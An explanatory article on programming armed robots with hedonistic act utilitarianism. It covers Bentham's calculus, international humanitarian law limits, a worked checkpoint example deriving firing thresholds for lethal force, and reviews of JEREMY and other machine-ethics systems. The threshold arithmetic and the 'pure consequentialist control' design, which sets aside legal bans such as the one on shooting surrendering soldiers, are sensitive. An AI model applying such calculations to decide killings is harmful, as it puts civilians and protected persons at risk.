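# Utilitarian decision rules for robots that may use lethal force

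## What is hedonistic act utilitarianism, and what limits apply to lethal force?

Hedonistic act utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the available one with the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published its best-known early statement in 1789, with instructions for adding up pleasures and pains that read much like an algorithm. JEREMY, a program of the mid-2000s named after him, was among the first attempts to run an ethical theory on a computer. Researchers have also proposed a form of the calculation for armed robots, whose options include killing someone. Such a robot would also operate under the law of war, where the first question is who the target is rather than how much suffering the act will cause.

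### The parts of the theory

Utilitarianism combines several claims, and a designer could build some of them into a robot without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic version into eleven claims, most of them logically independent. Four matter most when a robot is deciding whether to shoot.

According to act utilitarianism, consequences alone determine whether an act is right. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) repeats a test case from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. An act utilitarian has to break the promise, but Ross thought only a much larger gap could justify doing so. For an act utilitarian, a treaty, an order or a white flag also matters morally only because of the consequences of disregarding it. Ignoring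 a white flag, for instance, can teach enemy soldiers that surrender will not save them, so they fight to the death.

The theory also applies to each act individually, whereas rule utilitarians judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Eggleston pictures an agent with seven possible acts, ranks the resulting worlds by total well-being, and counts as right any act that leads to a top-ranked world. Since the ranking covers only the available acts, an agent with only bad options acts rightly by choosing the least bad. A machine's choice therefore depends heavily on the list of options its programmer writes. If the programmer forgets to include a warning shot, the best act on the list may be a killing that a warning would have made unnecessary.

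Hedonistic utilitarianism counts only pleasure and pain, and defines welfare as the first minus the second. Bentham wrote in *The Principle of Utility*, the first chapter of his 1789 book, that mankind is governed by "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure". Many later consequentialists disagree. Preference utilitarians count the satisfaction of desires, and pluralists add goods such as knowledge, freedom and friendship. They often appeal to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people the experience of friends and achievements they don't have. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing to plug in would be irrational, and it does not seem irrational. Some hedonists reply that a person can be pleased *that* something is so only if it is so, and the machine cannot make it so. The dispute matters in war because, on the hedonistic view, a town's loss of self-government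 under occupation counts only as far as the townspeople feel worse for it.

Finally, everyone counts equally. Bentham wrote that "every individual in the country tells for one; no individual for more than one". His phrase covers only one country, but Eggleston defines the theory to include the well-being of any being, human or otherwise, in any place and at any time. An enemy conscript's pain therefore counts as much as the same pain in a friendly soldier. A smaller group's interests can still outweigh a larger group's. If a road scheme would slightly please many commuters but ruin a few residents, the residents' total loss may exceed the commuters' total gain. For this reason, both Eggleston and the Stanford Encyclopedia warn against the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number".

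### Bentham's seven circumstances

To add up pleasures and pains, we need to know how large each one is. Chapter IV of Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists seven "circumstances" that determine this. The examples here are new.

1. *Intensity*, the strength of the feeling. A deep burn hurts more than a graze.
2. *Duration*. Shrapnel in a knee can ache for forty years, while the ringing in the ears after a blast may fade in a day.
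3. *Certainty or uncertainty*. A bullet at close range will almost surely wound, and a shell that lands in an empty field may hurt nobody.
4. *Propinquity or remoteness*, meaning how soon the feeling comes. A wound hurts tonight; an illness from contaminated soil may begin in twenty years.
5. *Fecundity*, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow. The pain of losing a hand leads on to the misery of losing a trade.
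6. *Purity*, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow. The relief that morphine gives is impure if withdrawal comes after it.
7. *Extent*, the number of people who feel it. A broken pump may leave one house without water, or a whole district.

Bentham noted that fecundity and purity are strictly properties of the act, since they concern what comes after the first feeling. He also conceded that when people price a piece of land, they consider only how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it, and how soon. They never consider the intensity, fecundity or purity of the pleasures it will bring, because those depend on what each owner does with it.

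Propinquity, the nearness of a pleasure or pain in time, is hard to justify if well-being at any time matters, as it does on Eggleston's definition. A pain is no smaller for arriving in twenty years, though it may be less certain. A weapon programmed from Bentham's list would discount delayed harm, such as the soil in the fourth example, while one programmed from the modern definition would discount it only for uncertainty. The programmer has to choose between them, and the choice could change which act comes out best.

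### Which consequences, and for what use

Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly by this standard, though some utilitarians add that nobody should blame her. Others avoid this conclusion by judging an act by the consequences that were likely or foreseeable at the time.

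A machine has no such choice at the moment of acting, because the actual consequences do not exist yet. It can only work with expected welfare: the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For an act $a$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EW(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, W(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome given the act and $W(o)$ is its total of pleasure minus pain. A small chance of a very bad outcome can outweigh a large chance of a mildly good one.

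It matters whose probabilities are used. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he is not paying attention. He does not foresee their illness, but he easily could have. A robot with a poor camera is in a similar position. It may calculate correctly from its own estimates but miss a child in the doorway whom a better sensor would have detected. If foreseeable consequences determine whether an act is right, correct arithmetic does not make the shot right, and the engineers who chose the camera bear some responsibility.

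The distinction between a *criterion of rightness* and a *decision procedure* matters a good deal for machines. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone reasons by it, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to golf, where physical laws govern the ball's flight but golfers need not calculate forces before a shot. Similarly, total welfare could determine which acts are right even if people do better by keeping promises and following rules of thumb. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow his process before every moral judgment, only to keep it in mind. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, goes further and argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

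*Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the "simplest and most obvious" version of act-consequentialism as one that combines an act-consequentialist criterion of right and wrong with an act-consequentialist procedure for making decisions. Someone who programs a weapon to choose its actions by the theory adopts this version. Because the criterion and the procedure are separate, a person can accept the theory as an account of right and wrong and still object to the weapon.

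### The legal limits on force

A commander can obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, without bringing about the best outcome, and a violation can still lead to a good one. Most of the relevant rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. It came into force on 7 December 1978, and 169 states had agreed to be bound by it by April 2010, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Some states are still not parties. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains many of the same rules, but governments dispute how far it extends.

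*Distinction*, set out in Article 48, is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks directed at civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under Article 50 an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Whether something is a lawful target can change within an hour. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

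*Military necessity* is the requirement that force serve a legitimate military purpose. It rules out destruction for revenge or for show. It does not justify every act that would help a military operation. For example, a patrol may not shoot its prisoners so that it can move faster.

*Proportionality* protects civilians who are not the target. Under Article 51, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker could expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Lawyers disagree about how to interpret "excessive", but the test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that goes wrong through a freak accident need not breach it.

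Article 57 adds *precautions in attack*. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, so a person or machine has to keep monitoring the situation after the decision to attack.

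Article 41 prohibits attacking anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves, provided that the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It applies when the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that the person is in this condition. The rule does not allow an attacker to weigh consequences, so it protects even a surrendering sniper who will probably escape and kill again. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons can respect this rule in practice. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using them against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, towards the wounded, sick and surrendering as well as towards civilians.

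Armed forces also issue *rules of engagement*, orders stating when and how a force may or must use its weapons. A commander can use them to narrow what the law permits, for example by requiring a shouted warning or a superior's approval, but not to authorise what the law forbids. Outside armed conflict, human rights law is stricter and, as the ICRC summarises it, allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

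### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) sorts weapons by the human's place in the "loop". A pistol is in-the-loop because it does nothing until a person pulls the trigger. A self-aiming rifle that times its own shot after a person picks the target is on-the-loop. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area is out-of-the-loop. The entry also puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome in this last category. An off switch does not change the category if events move too fast for anyone to use it.

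Governments have been drafting their own definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It covers them even if a human has set the target's parameters, for example by choosing the class of targets. In September 2026 the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. At the same session Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said for the record that accepting the group's text did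 not mean accepting it as settled customary law.

No treaty specific to autonomous weapons exists yet. In November 2026, CCW members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding one (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cite growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying such weapons.

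### Three designs

None of these definitions specifies how the weapon makes its choices. A sentry gun, for example, is autonomous but has no ethics built in. Three designs for making those choices are worth comparing.

Under *pure consequentialist control*, the machine does whatever it calculates will have the best consequences, with no act ruled out beforehand. If $A$ is the set of available acts, it performs the act in $A$ with the highest $EW(a)$. The law matters only through its good and bad effects, such as reprisals or a loss of trust.

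*Constrained optimisation* removes the forbidden acts before comparing the rest. If $F$ is the set of acts that the law or the rules of engagement forbid, the machine performs the act with the highest $EW(a)$ among those in $A$ but outside $F$. It never scores a shot at a surrendering soldier, so it cannot choose that shot, however large the expected benefit.

The remaining design makes no welfare calculation. It fires only under conditions its programmers specify, such as the speed and heading of an incoming rocket. Whether it behaves lawfully depends on those conditions and on where people deploy it. Since it cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a commander has to make that judgment before switching it on, or keep it away from civilians.

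Given the same options and estimates, pure consequentialist control and constrained optimisation produce the same act unless the highest-scoring act is forbidden. How often a forbidden act scores highest depends on the numbers that go into $P$ and $W$.

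## How would the calculation run, step by step?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham follows the seven circumstances with a short procedure for judging an act. He starts with one person whose interests the act seems to affect most immediately. He adds up the pleasures and pains that the act first produces in that person, then adds those that follow from them. The total pleasure minus the total pain is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. He repeats this for everyone else concerned and combines the results into a single balance for the community.

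That balance covers only one act. To choose between acts, an agent has to run the whole procedure for each and compare the results.

A robot would also need abilities that Bentham could assume his human readers had. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented at a workshop in 1991, Gips lists four: describing the situation, generating possible actions, predicting each action's results, and evaluating those results. He regards only the evaluation as the "ethical" component, and concedes that predicting an action's effects is extremely difficult to program.

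For the evaluation, Gips gives a general form that covers many theories besides utilitarianism:

$$\sum_i w_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the pleasure or other good that person $i$ receives and $w_i$ is the weight that person carries. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Some critics who find utilitarianism unjust would give more weight to people who are worse off. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. An army that wanted its machine to favour its own soldiers could do so by changing a few of these weights, and the machine would then no longer be utilitarian, even if the rest of the program stayed the same.

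### The checkpoint case

Suppose an autonomous weapon guards a military checkpoint, and a car approaches without slowing down. The car holds either one suicide bomber, with probability $p$, or a family of four, with probability $1-p$, and there is no time to find out more. The example leaves out a great deal to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

The first step is to list the acts. Here, the weapon can fire at the occupants, shoot to disable the car, or do nothing.

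The next step is to list the outcomes of each act. Firing kills everyone in the car. Disabling shots do not hurt a family, but they fail to stop a bomber one time in five, and his bomb then kills six soldiers. If the weapon does nothing, a family drives through safely, but a bomber always reaches the soldiers and kills all six. The bomber dies whatever the weapon does, even if disabling shots stop him short of the checkpoint, because he then sets off the bomb with nobody near.

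The people affected are the bomber, the four family members and the six soldiers. A real calculation would also have to include their relatives, the people living nearby and anyone the next attack might hurt.

The next step is to assign each person a number for pleasure or pain. In this case every death counts as the same loss, which avoids most of the hard question of how bad a death is on a hedonistic scale. Whatever the size of that loss, the act with the fewest expected deaths has the highest expected welfare.

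The probabilities come from combining the two uncertainties. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance that a family is in the car is 0.3. The chance that disabling shots end with six dead soldiers is $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, because there must be a bomber and the shots must fail.

All that remains is to multiply, add and choose. At $p = 0.7$ the expected deaths are:

- firing: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.90$
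- disabling: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.14 \times 6 = 1.54$
- doing nothing: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 6 = 4.90$

So the weapon should shoot to disable. If there were a hundred such cars, seventy with bombers and thirty with families, firing on all of them would kill 70 bombers and 120 civilians. Disabling all of them would lead to the deaths of the same 70 bombers and, on average, 84 soldiers.

The average doesn't show how the deaths are spread. Firing kills either one person or four. Disabling leads to no deaths 30% of the time, one death 56% of the time and seven deaths 14% of the time, so it has the best average, but its worst case is worse than that of firing. A commander might well accept a somewhat worse average to avoid losing a whole squad at once. That preference doesn't affect the calculation unless losing six people together causes more suffering than losing six people separately.

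### The firing threshold

If the other numbers stay the same, the calculation favours lethal fire whenever $p$, the probability that a target is hostile, is above a fixed value called the *firing threshold*. The weapon can therefore compare each car's $p$ with this threshold instead of redoing the whole sum.

Let $C$ be the number of civilian lives at stake and $S$ the number of soldiers. The bomber's death adds the same amount to every act, so it cancels out of the comparison. Firing then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and disabling has an expected cost of $0.2pS$. Firing is better when

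$$(1-p)\,C < 0.2\,p\,S, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C + 0.2S}.$$

With four civilians and six soldiers, the threshold is $4/5.2$, or about 0.77. The comparison with doing nothing is the same except that a bomber always gets through, so 0.2 becomes 1 and the threshold falls to $4/10$, or 0.40. Disabling is better than doing nothing at any probability above zero, because it does not harm the family and stops most bombers.

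The gap between 0.40 and 0.77 depends on one option, disabling the car. If the programmer had left that option out, then at $p = 0.5$ the weapon would compare 2.50 expected deaths from firing with 3.50 from doing nothing, and it would fire. With the option included, it would disable the car instead, which gives 1.10 expected deaths.

The threshold also depends on how reliable the disabling shots are. If they failed half the time instead of one time in five, it would drop to 0.57. If they failed one time in ten, it would rise to 0.87. A more reliable way of stopping cars would therefore make the robot kill in fewer cases, with no change to its ethics. If the robot were alone at the checkpoint, with no soldiers, $S$ would be zero and firing could never beat disabling, because the calculation counts pain and losing a machine causes none.

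Doctors use the same algebra. They often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic answer, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H},$$

where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. At the checkpoint, "treating" means firing. The harm of firing on the wrong car is $C$, and the benefit of firing on the right one, compared with disabling it, is $0.2S$. Put those in and the medical formula becomes the firing threshold.

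*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of how much the probability needed to justify acting can vary. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, because the treatment is so toxic. Firing on a car is like chemotherapy in that a mistake does serious harm. But when the alternative is doing nothing, the calculation permits firing at a 40% probability that the car is a threat, because the six soldiers at risk outnumber the family of four who might be inside.

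The formula assumes that the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues point out, doctors define some diseases by the event the treatment is supposed to prevent, such as another blood clot, so the risk of that event is counted twice. An engineer could make a similar mistake with the checkpoint weapon if she trained a classifier on past attacks in which the bomber got through despite disabling shots. For the car in our case, the classifier would output 0.14, which already includes the one-in-five failure rate. Using this figure as $p$ and multiplying by 0.2 again would give 0.17 expected soldier deaths from disabling instead of 0.84.

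Unequal weights shift the threshold too. An army that counted each of its soldiers twice would replace $S$ with $2S$ and get a threshold of 0.63. An army that counted each civilian twice would get 0.87. If both armies faced the same car at $p = 0.7$, the first army's weapon would fire and the second army's would not. A utilitarian has to reject both weightings, even the one that favors civilians, because utilitarianism counts every life equally.

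### JEREMY and the 2007 formula

JEREMY, a program described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), runs this kind of calculation on input from a user. The user enters an action and the name of someone it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure for that person, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods: "very likely", "somewhat likely" or "not very likely". The user repeats this for each person and each action.

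The program turns the five levels of pleasure into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both, since they are equally right under the theory. The arithmetic is simple, and the user supplies all the knowledge of the world, including which actions are possible and whom they affect.

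JEREMY has no entry for how long a feeling lasts. In 2007 two of its three designers published a fuller formula that includes duration:

$$\text{total net pleasure} = \sum_{i} \left(\text{intensity}_i \times \text{duration}_i \times \text{probability}_i\right),$$

with the sum running over every individual $i$ whom the action affects. They suggested the same scale of 2 to −2 for intensity, and days as a unit of duration. The machine would compute this total for every alternative action and choose the highest.

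Including duration can reverse a ranking. A blast might be very likely to leave one bystander's ears ringing for a day and not very likely to leave another with a mild ache in the knee for forty years. Both feelings are "somewhat displeasurable", so JEREMY would score the ringing at $-1 \times 0.8 = -0.8$ and the knee at $-1 \times 0.2 = -0.2$, making the ringing four times worse. If each score is also multiplied by the duration in days, the ringing still scores $-0.8$, but the knee scores $-1 \times 14{,}600 \times 0.2 = -2{,}920$.

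The 2007 formula keeps four of Bentham's seven circumstances. Intensity, duration and certainty are the three factors, and extent is the number of people in the sum. The formula drops propinquity and has no separate terms for fecundity and purity. A programmer could restore those two by adding a separate product for each later feeling, such as the withdrawal that follows morphine, but the published formula has one product per person. The designers knew that the inputs were the hard part. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, write that the theory probably needs some scale for intensity and duration, and that a human following the theory would need the same information.

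Gips doubted that anyone could supply such a scale, calling it "a tremendous problem of measurement" to predict people's pleasure or well-being in a way that can be added up, or even compared between people. Multiplying and adding make sense only if one person's −2 is as bad as another's, and twice as bad as a −1. JEREMY's five labels do not establish that. A user who ranks a broken arm below a broken leg has only put them in order, but the program treats the gap between them as a measured quantity.

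### What rounded inputs do

JEREMY's designers deliberately simplified its inputs and asked only for rough estimates. They did not build it for weapons, but the checkpoint case is small enough to enter by hand, and it shows how badly rounding can distort the result.

Assume that a death is "very displeasurable", or −2, and that the user always picks the likelihood closest to the true one. At $p = 0.7$ the bomber's death becomes "very likely", at 0.8. The chance of killing the family is 0.3, which becomes "not very likely", at 0.2. The chance that disabling leads to the soldiers' deaths is 0.14, which also becomes 0.2. The totals are then:

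- firing: $-2 \times 0.8 + 4 \times (-2 \times 0.2) = -3.2$
- disabling: $-2 \times 0.8 + 6 \times (-2 \times 0.2) = -4.0$

JEREMY recommends firing. With exact probabilities on the same scale, firing would score −3.80 and disabling −3.08, so it would recommend disabling instead. Both rounding errors favour firing, because they shrink the family's risk by a third and increase the soldiers' risk by more than 40%. Over a hundred such cars, following the program would cause 36 extra deaths on average.

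The next table gives the exact expected number of deaths, including the bomber's, and JEREMY's scores for four values of $p$. Fewer deaths are better in the first three result columns, and scores closer to zero are better in the last three.

| Chance of a bomber | Deaths: fire | Deaths: disable | Deaths: do nothing | JEREMY: fire | JEREMY: disable | JEREMY: do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
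| 0.3 | 3.10 | 0.66 | 2.10 | −6.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.10 | 3.50 | −5.0 | −3.4 | −7.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 4.90 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −11.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1.98 | 6.30 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −11.2 |

JEREMY's scores are identical at 0.7 and 0.9, although the right act changes between them. Its recommendation switches from disabling to firing at 0.65, where the family's risk drops from "somewhat likely" to "not very likely". It should switch at 0.77, so between 0.65 and 0.77 the program recommends killing when disabling would save more lives.

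The top row contains a different error. At $p = 0.3$, JEREMY gives disabling the car and doing nothing the same score and would present them as equally right, although doing nothing leads to more than three times as many deaths. The scores match because the soldiers' risk is rounded to 0.2 in both cases, when it is 0.06 if the weapon disables the car and 0.3 if it does nothing.

This scale distorts small risks most, because its lowest likelihood is 0.2. Suppose a shot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing each of ten people in a market behind the car. JEREMY would score that risk at −4.0, a larger penalty than it gives for shooting the car's occupants in the case above. Using the actual probability, the score would be −0.02. A user could leave the market out to avoid this error, but then a real risk would count as zero.

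The severity scale also has a maximum. A user might enter both a death and a shattered leg as "very displeasurable", and JEREMY would then count two shattered legs as worse than one death. So the program could rank a killing above a crash that injures two people.

Most of this is easy to repair. If the program accepted any probability between 0 and 1, its recommendation at $p = 0.7$ would be correct, and hedonistic act utilitarianism does not require limiting the input to three likelihoods. However, a finer scale helps only if someone can estimate the probability that precisely, and a guard may be unable to tell 0.65 from 0.77.

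### Could a machine follow the theory as well as a person?

Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism as well as human beings, and perhaps better, "given the same data that human beings would need". They reasoned that an ideal version of a program like JEREMY would do the arithmetic strictly instead of estimating as people do, would be impartial, and would consider all the possible actions.

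Impartiality is the most convincing of the three. A soldier at the checkpoint will probably care more about the friends beside him than about strangers in a car. If he cares twice as much about them, his threshold is 0.63 and he shoots at $p = 0.7$. A machine that weighted all lives equally would not shoot, which would save those 36 lives per hundred cars.

Strict arithmetic is less valuable than it sounds, because JEREMY adds its numbers perfectly at $p = 0.7$ and still recommends the wrong act. A guard who did no sums but felt uneasy about shooting into a car would choose the right one. The designers also rightly considered the theory consistent, meaning that it never makes the same act in the same circumstances both right and wrong, but a program with rough inputs can lose this property. For example, two users may agree that the chance of a family is 30% but describe it differently. JEREMY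 recommends firing if the user enters "not very likely" and disabling if the user enters "somewhat likely".

JEREMY evaluates only the actions its user enters, not every possible action. A more thorough machine would need Gips's second component, a way of generating possible actions, which the arithmetic does not provide.

The claim also concerns only how well a machine can follow the theory, which the same three researchers then abandoned because it can permit killing one person to save several. It assumes that the machine already has the data. The researchers knew that obtaining data was a problem for AI in general, and they built advisers before autonomous machines partly because an adviser can ask a human for missing information. At the checkpoint, JEREMY would need nineteen entries, each with a level of pleasure and a likelihood: five people for firing and seven each for disabling and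 doing nothing. An autonomous weapon would have to produce all of them from its own sensors and software before the car arrived.

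## What have researchers built, and where did it fail?

JEREMY did only the arithmetic, and its user had to supply everything else. Later projects tried to automate some of the user's work. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems or detailed designs that include some ethical theory, and found that nearly all the consequentialist ones use act utilitarianism. Little of this work reached a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts, one of them Winfield's own, that had given robots even limited moral principles. None of the projects described here gave its program control of a weapon.

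### A household robot that stayed on paper

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) outlines a home robot that would mop floors, make tea and clean worktops while protecting its user's health. Nobody had built or tested it. The design uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. One network tracks the user's health, and another tracks hazards in the house, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third adds the robot's possible acts and the value of their outcomes.

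A planner then looks for the best act in every situation the robot might meet. It treats the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that act $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s)$ for being in each state. In the standard textbook form, the long-term value of a state is

$$U(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,U(s'),$$

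where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. This lets the robot allow for its own later choices, which JEREMY cannot do. It might put off mopping, for example, because the user usually walks through the kitchen at that hour. At the checkpoint, a planner of this kind could consider lowering a barrier before any car came near.

The values run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. Cloos argued that the scale is not arbitrary, because healthy values for blood pressure or temperature are the same across the species. That may justify the two endpoints, but it doesn't determine the values between them. He suggested −800 for a fever of 104°F. A robot that maximised expected value on these numbers would choose an 85% chance of death and a 15% chance of perfect health over the certainty of a 104°F fever, since the gamble is worth $0.85 \times (-1000) + 0.15 \times 1000 = -700$.

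Cloos planned to take the probabilities from medical experts, case studies and published statistics, and adjust them to the user's medical history. Any gap in that knowledge would affect the robot's behaviour. For example, Cloos lists giving aspirin among the "non-threatening actions" for an emergency, and mentions strokes in particular. But some strokes are caused by bleeding, which aspirin can make worse, and doctors need a brain scan to identify them. If nobody had entered bleeding as a possible cause, the robot would give aspirin even though its calculations were correct.

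The first version also fell short of hedonistic act utilitarianism because it measured bodily functioning and monitored only one person. Cloos planned to measure pleasure and pain with questionnaires in a second version and to add a second person in a third. An armed robot would have to consider several people from the start, and it could not use questionnaires to assess people in an approaching car.

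### A robot that simulates before it acts

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, did build something. Their robot A, a small wheeled machine, ran a simulation of itself and its surroundings to see what each possible act would lead to. They introduce the idea with a robot, a person and a hole in the ground, and score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
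|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the act that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. Minimising the sum of the danger to the robot and the danger to the person would lead to the same choice, since the total for this act is 8 and the totals for the others are 10 or 20. But if the collision had a danger of 7 for the robot, the total would be 11, and a robot that minimised the sum would let her fall, while a robot following the rule would still save her. A hedonistic utilitarian should prefer the rule, because the robot feels no pain.

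In the experiments, a second robot, H, played the person, and the hole was a virtual square 60 cm wide. Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible actions, each 10 seconds into the future. When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its route, blocked H and then went on to its goal.

The third experiment added another robot, H2, so that two "people" approached the hole simultaneously from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the software favoured neither H nor H2, and A tried to rescue both until it was too late to reach either. A succeeded in other runs because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the software sometimes detected danger to one of them first,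 and A went to that one.

Act utilitarianism can handle this case. Saving H and saving H2 are equally good, so either is right, and saving neither is worse. The failure probably came from how A scored its destinations. It gave extra value to places near a robot in danger, so when two robots affect the score equally, a spot between them can score well even though A will save neither from there. Scoring destinations by the number of robots saved would rank that spot last.

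Rechecking the choice twice a second causes a related problem, even with a perfect score. Suppose the checkpoint weapon's estimate of $p$ fluctuates between 0.75 and 0.79 as its camera refreshes. The firing threshold is 0.77, so the weapon would keep switching between shooting to kill and shooting to disable. An engineer can prevent this by making the weapon keep to a choice unless another becomes clearly better, but expected welfare doesn't determine how much better it should be.

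The set-up also removed most of the difficulty of perception and prediction for A. Overhead tracking supplied the robots' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop. The researchers had programmed the surroundings in advance, so A could not respond if the surroundings changed. H drove in a straight line unless something blocked it. People are harder to simulate, especially if they know that a machine is watching them. Winfield and colleagues claimed only that their robot pointed to a way of engineering a minimally ethical one, not that an ethicist would accept theirs as ethical.

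### Utilitarianism written as logic

Other researchers wrote the theory as logical rules instead of simulating a physical scene. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) complained that programmers often put moral answers directly into a machine, leaving it nothing to reason about. They wanted to move the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". Their framework can represent several ethical theories and uses the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. An act-utilitarian rule in such a framework might forbid an act if another available act has a higher total value. The program works out what each act causes, adds up the values and applies the rule.

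An inspector can trace a verdict back through the rules and facts that produced it, which a bare score doesn't allow. But the program takes over less of the work than it seems to, because somebody still has to write down what causes what and how good or bad each result is. If the checkpoint program is given the fact "disabling shots stop the car" without the one-in-five failure rate, it can produce a logically valid proof that disabling is best at every value of $p$.

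HERA, a software library by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), lets a robot apply several principles to the same case. It includes utilitarianism, the principle of double effect, a rule against doing harm and a Pareto principle, which in its usual form rejects an act if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The researchers expected more people to accept a plan that satisfied several principles. When the principles conflict, the robot can show its uncertainty and ask people what they think is right. At the checkpoint with $p = 0.9$, the utilitarian calculation favours firing, while a strict rule against harm forbids a shot that may kill a family. A robot in a home could stop and ask, but the example assumes the car leaves no time for that.

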